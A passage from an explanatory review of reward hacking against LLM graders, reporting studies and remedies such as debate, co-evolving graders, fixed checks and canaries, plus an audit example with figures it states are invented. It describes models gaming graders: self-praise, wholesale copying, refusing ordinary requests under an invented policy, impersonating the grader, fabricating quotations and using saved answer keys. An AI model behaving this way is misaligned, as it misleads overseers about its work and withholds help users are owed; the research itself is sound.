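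Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature already appeared more often in good answers, probably because the model learned the two together. In the other two settings, the model never exploited the bonus. Wang and colleagues think the rewarded behaviour was too rare for the model to find in time, which fits the results of Lyu and colleagues.

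On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and training without a bonus raised this to 47.4.

| Feature that earned the bonus | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Particular words | 44.4 |
| Blessings | 43.2 |
| Self-praise | 36.1 |

Two of the three models that exploited the bonus still scored slightly higher than the untrained model, although they missed most of the improvement they could have had. Only self-praise left the model clearly worse than before training.

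Models can also learn to praise their own answers without anyone deliberately introducing the self-praise. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes rubric-trained answers that assert their own correctness or claim to meet the rubric. When the researchers regraded these answers with instructions to give no credit for such claims and to quote supporting text for every content criterion, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The original grader had therefore given about half of its credit for content that couldn't be found under the stricter instructions.

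### When a cheap check replaces the grader

Running a strong grader on every answer takes a lot of compute, so developers often reward a simpler property that a good grader would also reward. In search-based question answering, where a model retrieves passages and writes an answer from them, one such property is the share of the answer's sentences that the passages support. A small checking model can estimate this share with little compute.

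Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show why this reward encourages copying. If a share ρ of the sentences is copied, the passages support a share s_c of the copied sentences and s_a of those the model wrote itself, then

reward = s_a + ρ · (s_c − s_a)

In one human-labelled dataset, the passages failed to support 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of the others. A model with those rates could raise its reward from 0.878 to 0.981 by copying every sentence, without getting any better at writing reliable sentences of its own.

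Training found this shortcut. The table gives results for a 9-billion-parameter model on one set of questions.

| Training | Reward | Words copied | Answer length | Refusals | Match with reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 words | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 words | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Reward with KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 words | 14.7% | 41.8% |
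| Reward with copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 words | 64.5% | 20.2% |

When the model was trained on the reward alone, its score became nearly perfect, but its answers lost much of their content. The copying penalty reduced copying, but the model then declined to answer most questions. It also wrote many sentences that were true because they contained almost no information, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Its answers matched the reference answers less closely than they did without the penalty.

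Pham and colleagues got better results by changing the reward to credit only sentences that the model wrote itself, that add something to the question and that the passages support. Across several models and datasets, this typically cut the error rate of the model's own sentences by 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. But two LLM graders that compared whole answers rated the trained model's answers about equal to the untrained model's.

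Rewards for surface features can fail more severely. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model to write text that looked like a lawyer's work, and the model's accuracy on yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50% to 7%. The whole fall came from answers that ran out of space before saying yes or no, because the reward favoured length. The model did not choose the wrong side more often.

An LLM grader can be much safer than a stand-in of this kind. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), models explained decisions by citing the features behind them, and the researchers could calculate exactly how good each explanation was. One stand-in rewarded explanations whose cited features were enough to determine the decision. The model learned to cite more features than necessary, in one case eight when three were enough. The stand-in's score ended at 0.94, while true quality fell from 0.73 to 0.67.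 Training the same model on an LLM grader's verdicts raised true quality from 0.73 to 0.87.

### Training that improved the held-out measure

In the study by Yue and Vance, training with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the grader also raised the true score on new questions, by about 5 points out of 100 on average. The score rose for both models and all three sets of questions. Sonnet had no access to the correct answers during training. The result slightly overstates the improvement, because Sonnet also helped to decide which test answers were right. However, people agreed with its decisions on 93% of the answers they checked.

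Most of that gain came from better choices about when to say "I don't know". The models could learn much of this without any grader. Yue and Vance rewarded a model for giving the answer most of its samples had agreed on before training, and it improved nearly as much as it did when rewarded for matching the answer key. It also kept about nine in ten of the former-state capitals.

These successes don't show how long the improvement would last. Yue and Vance trained for only 120 steps, with a penalty that kept the models close to where they had started. In the medical runs by Yang, Guo and colleagues, the stronger grader's score was also still rising at step 120, and it didn't start to fall until about step 240.

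## Can the grader or the loop be made hard to exploit?

A grader can't commit to one correct answer before scoring open-ended work such as essays. Researchers have instead tried making the grader reason before it scores, training a second model to argue against the work, and revising the grader as the work changes. Another approach is to leave the grader unchanged and limit which decisions depend on its grade.

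### Graders that reason before scoring

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, so a reasoning grader might catch a trick that a grader without this step would miss. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality. They had it score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, then used the scores to train smaller graders with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained ordinary graders to give the score directly, and reasoning graders first to imitate the large model's written reasoning and then to predict its scores.

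The researchers then trained small chat models against these graders for up to 1,200 steps. With ordinary graders, every chat model ended up scoring high with its own grader and poorly with GPT-OSS-120B. A larger grader only delayed the drop in the GPT-OSS-120B score, and neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written for each question prevented it.

With reasoning graders of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the score from GPT-OSS-120B kept rising too, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues also read the outputs, which showed that reasoning had not solved the problem, despite the rising score. A model based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse ordinary requests. Asked for an essay about good habits, it cited an invented policy against writing essays, added a fake marker for the end of its reply, and praised its own refusal. It used this strategy consistently in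 the roughly 100 outputs they inspected.

The trick also worked on a grader that had not been used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 rated this model's replies above those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The model was small and refused to write, yet this result ranked it above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. The researchers rewrote GPT-OSS-120B's instructions several times to counter the trick, but it still gave the refusals high scores.

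So GPT-OSS-120B, the standard of quality, had also been fooled, and one comparison suggests how. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning graders without GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning, the chat models fooled only their own graders and got low scores from GPT-OSS-120B. Yet one of these graders agreed with GPT-OSS-120B on ordinary answers almost as well as its counterpart trained with that reasoning (85.1 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). The small graders that imitated the reasoning probably picked up GPT-OSS-120B's blind spots, so a trick that worked on them also worked on it.

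This may also explain why Raychev and colleagues found the opposite, that reasoning graders usually trained worse story writers. Their standard of quality was a model that gave verdicts without reasoning. In both studies, the graders that worked like the standard did better. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, the writers trained by graders without reasoning won 42, which is no clear advantage for either kind. Reasoning makes graders more accurate on ordinary work, but neither study shows that it makes them harder to exploit.

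### Two models that argue before the grader

In a debate, a second model looks for faults that the grader might miss. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) Each exchange had four steps:

1. A model called Alice writes a solution.
2. A model called Bob reads it and writes a short critique, with a limit of between 50 and 150 words depending on the run.
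3. A weaker model, the grader, reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. Alice's reward is the share of the eight verdicts in Alice's favour, and Bob's is the rest. If six verdicts accept the answer, Alice gets 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

Alice and Bob are the same model with different instructions, so training changes both, while the grader stays fixed. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that users of the finished model would see only Alice's first reply; Bob exists to make the reward more accurate.

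| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Grader alone | 72.6% |
| Grader after a debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the grader and the answer key, although the gain was only two points. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps with Bob, whereas without Bob it fell after the peak while the reward kept rising. This is valuable when a developer has no answer key for deciding when to stop.

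Without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the grader or Bob, and about 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The grader's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as its checking became superficial. In the debate runs, Alice didn't develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts.

Some of the delay may simply have come from weaker optimisation pressure on Alice's solutions at each step. To keep the debate stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and spent about half of each batch training Bob.

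Bob also exploited the grader. In early runs without a word limit, Bob won almost every exchange by writing at length, and accuracy collapsed. Even with the limit, Bob used bold type and capitals and insisted on "catastrophic" flaws. Some runs told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but Bob learned to attack them anyway because it was rewarded for winning. When the researchers weakened the grader by switching off its reasoning, Bob often made up quotations from Alice's solution. With this weaker grader, letting Alice reply to Bob brought accuracy close to that of the main debate runs.

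Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence lawyer, who argues one side whether or not it is right. They don't mind if Bob lies, as long as Alice's first answer is correct. That is reasonable in mathematics, where the grader can redo a disputed step. In an essay, Bob might fairly object that the librarian's figures don't show who made the extra visits, or might call a sound conclusion baseless. The grader would have much less evidence for telling the fair objection from the false one. An essay writer trained against Bob might also learn to claim very little. Kenton and colleagues tested only mathematics and expect subjective tasks to be harder.

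Brown-Cohen and Kenton also suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws unless something in the process prevents it. Their view is close to the critics' general claim, even though they are building a remedy.

### Graders that change with the work

If a fixed grader is the problem, one could update it. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) found that a frozen grader of AI-made images agreed less and less with an outside panel as the image generator changed. In *J-Zero* (2026), a model stopped improving when it reached the limit of what its frozen grader could distinguish, while a model whose grader trained alongside it kept improving. An early version of the idea, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), had one model write answers, grade them, and then grade its own grading. Its grades came to agree more with people's, but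 its answers kept getting longer, so the researchers had to add a length control.

*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI agents without changing any model's weights. One agent, the solver, does tasks such as editing a spreadsheet, and a grader scores and criticises the result. A third agent then revises the written instructions, alternating each round between the grader's and the solver's. The grader starts with empty instructions and never sees a correct answer. The table compares the solver's results with those of the better of two methods that kept the grader fixed. Grader agreement is how often the grader gave the better of two outputs a higher score, with ties counting as half.

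| Task | Solver at start | Fixed grader | DUET | Grader agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions | 92.8 | 94.4 | 96.5 | 67.9 → 75.0 |
| Customer service | 80.3 | 84.7 | 89.4 | 88.7 → 89.3 |
| Professional work in Excel | 47.6 | 50.7 | 52.2 | 68.4 → 78.5 |
| Spreadsheet editing | 72.6 | 82.8 | 84.7 | 71.9 → 72.8 |

The solver improved on all four, and on customer service and spreadsheet editing a fixed check measures success, not another LLM grade. It is less clear that a better grader caused the improvement. In a variant that chose its practice tasks in rotation, the solver still reached 95.9 on financial questions, although the grader's agreement fell from 67.9 to 62.7. When both agents started with deliberately harmful instructions, the solver reached 95.8 but the grader hardly improved. The agent that revises the instructions also compares the grader's comments with the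 actual files and searches the web, so it may be correcting for a poor grader.

If the grader is revised along with the model it grades, both may settle on the same mistake. *Self-Verifier Capture* shows this happening with an image grader updated five times on labels it had produced itself. Each update brought a brief recovery, but the peak correlation with the outside panel fell from 0.50 to 0.19. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026), a model learned to write code and to judge it using the same small set of trainable weights. It drifted from its original behaviour under all three settings meant to restrain it.

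Proposals to prevent joint drift use evidence from outside the loop. DUET uses a separate set of labelled tasks to choose which versions to keep and when to stop, though Gao, Pal and colleagues report comparable results without that set. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) retrains its grader only on judgements that are consistent with the final outcome. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) mixes a fixed reference into every update of the grader, but this reference is neutral when no human preferences are available. The claim that its loop settles without collapsing is a conjecture. For essays, the outside evidence would have to come from readers, so updating the grader wouldn't remove the need for them.

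### Longer rule lists, more lenient graders

A simpler way to update a grader is to add a rule whenever someone discovers a new trick. *CARE* (2026) criticises existing methods of revising rubrics during training for adding criteria without limit. Long lists have their own drawback, which Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) measured at Princeton in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. They gave six graders 500 conversations and 57 rules simplified from those OpenAI publishes for its models. The graders judged the conversations against each rule alone and then against the whole list at once.

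In one conversation, a chatbot tells a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as breaking the rule against regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violations when given all 57. The project page for *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* has a similar case, in which a chatbot tells someone who feels "buzzed" to drive instead of a drunker friend.

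Depending on the grader, 65% to 79% of the rules got significantly different verdicts inside the list, and nearly all of these shifts were towards leniency. The graders were applying each rule more loosely rather than making mistakes when adding up the results, since their overall verdicts matched the verdicts they gave on individual rules in the same reply.

The share of conversations in which the two methods disagreed rose from about 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Some of that rise comes simply from making more checks. If a grader wrongly flagged 1% of innocent conversations on each rule, and its errors were independent, 57 separate checks would flag 44% of them. Since these rules have no answer key, the study can't show how often the long list makes graders too lenient or how often single checks make them too strict.

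Requiring a verdict on every rule reduced the disagreement for three graders and increased it for two. Training helped more. Liao and colleagues trained one grader to match its own single-rule verdicts, which cut its inconsistency on new conversations from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules to state priorities and exemptions also helped. The researchers didn't test whether a more consistent grader is harder to exploit in training. For an essay rubric, it seems prudent to check the most important criterion, such as a ban on invented facts, in a separate call.

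### The grader as adviser

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agrees with defenders that only language-model graders can assess meaning on a large scale, and with critics that a search will find the grader's errors. Wahi therefore proposes keeping the grader's advice but letting fixed checks decide. The proposal draws on months of running loops that rewrote the instructions of AI agents for contract review, legal compliance and code assessment.

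Wahi lists eleven ways the scores went wrong, and some had little to do with the grader's judgement. In one loop, the optimiser replaced a code grader's whole rubric with a placeholder. The grader's replies no longer contained scores, so the software filled in a 3 out of 5 each time. These default scores happened to be closer to people's scores than the original grader's had been, and the loop promoted the placeholder as its best version. In other runs, agents found saved answer keys and scored 100% on a test where they scored 68% without them. Another loop filled the agent's explanations with terms the grader rewarded. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding defects.

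In Wahi's design, no single component can both propose a change and apply it. The loop keeps a proposed change p to the instructions S only if

M(p) = 1, T(p) = 1 and R(S + p) ≥ R(S)

M equals 1 if the change passes all the mechanical checks, such as a limit on the number of edits. T is the grader's approval, and R is the pass rate on a set of test cases. The grader can block a change, but its approval can't override a failed mechanical check or a drop in the pass rate.

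Over about 50 rounds, these checks stopped 13 changes. The grader had approved six of them, but they lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. This is a good reason to run the changed agent instead of asking a grader to read the change. Wahi also plants *canaries*, test cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

R is the weak point because, in some of the tests, an LLM grader decides whether each case passes, so the deciding number still consists of LLM verdicts. The rule would probably have accepted the change that took the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. Holding back some cases wouldn't have exposed the problem if the same grader marked those too.

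The evidence that the improvements carry over to new cases is also weak. On the largest set of tests, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for optimising and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. But 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases, and rerunning an unchanged set could change the result by one case.

Checking takes a lot of compute too. In one run, the models that proposed and reviewed the changes used about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests used about 45 million. Someone also has to write the fixed checks and keep them consistent with the agents' instructions. In Wahi's system, the instructions allowed up to four edits, but the fixed check rejected more than two.

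Essays offer fewer things to check mechanically, but the librarian could still require every figure to match the door counter or the register, and set a length limit. No fixed check can decide whether the paragraph reads better, so the librarian has to judge that, using the grade as advice.

### An audit of one edit loop

Suppose the county wants to use a five-round edit loop for reports from all its library branches. Wang and colleagues describe a grade as the sum of true quality, the grader's bias and noise, and an audit has to separate the three. *EvoRS* (2026) argues that a grader must be tested on work produced during optimisation as well as on a fixed set of examples, so the audit uses the loop's own output. All the figures below are invented.

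The county takes 100 reports and saves the version from each round. It also has the same model rewrite the originals five times with only an instruction to improve the text, and no grades or comments. Two graders from other companies, neither of which the loop has used, score every version under the same rubric. Each branch manager checks the new factual claims in their branch's report.

The county sets its stopping rule before it sees any results. It will stop at the first version where the unseen graders' average fails to rise by at least 0.2 points or more than 5 reports contain a new false claim, and it will use the version before that one. For 100 reports, 0.2 points is roughly the margin of error if the changes in grade have a standard deviation of one point.

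Inside the loop, the average grade rises from 8.0 to 11.2 out of 15. The county then has the loop's grader score each version three more times in new conversations.

| Version | Loop's grader, new conversations | Unseen graders | Unseen graders, ungraded rewrites | Reports with a new false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.3 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 0 |
| Round 1 | 9.6 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 2 |
| Round 2 | 10.2 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 3 |
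| Round 3 | 10.5 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 6 |
| Round 4 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 8.7 | 8 |
| Round 5 | 10.7 | 9.2 | 8.8 | 11 |

Re-grading reduces the rise in score from 3.2 points to 2.4. The other 0.8 points came from chance and from the grader seeing its own earlier comments. The unseen graders' scores rise by only 1.3 points, and rewriting without a grader accounts for 0.9 points of that. After round two, the loop's grader keeps raising its scores while the unseen graders don't, and false claims accumulate. The selection rule picks round two, where rewriting with the grader's comments gains about 0.5 points more than rewriting without them.

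Ten of the reports are canaries. They come from branches with broken door counters, so a revision can include the number of visits the rubric requires only if the number is made up. None of the ten has a visit figure at round two, but four have one by round five.

The unseen graders may share some of the loop grader's errors, as panels of graders often do. The county has also used their scores to make a decision, so they no longer count as a held-out check. It runs the loop on 200 more reports and asks council officers, who normally read such reports, to compare versions without knowing which is which. The officers prefer the version from two graded rounds to the one from two ungraded rounds for 120 of the 200 reports (60%), and the round-two version to the round-five version for 116 (58%). Each percentage has a margin of error of about 7 points, so both preferences are probably real. The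 county keeps the loop and cuts it to two rounds. If the officers had shown no preference between graded and ungraded rewriting, the county could have dropped the grader.

At ten minutes each, the 400 comparisons take about 67 hours, which is reasonable for a loop that will edit thousands of reports. Someone with a single essay can run a smaller test by grading the first and last drafts several times in new conversations, trying a different grader, and asking a colleague to choose between the drafts without telling them which is newer. The county's result applies only to this grader, rubric and editing model, so the county would need to repeat the test on a fresh sample of reports whenever it changed one of them.
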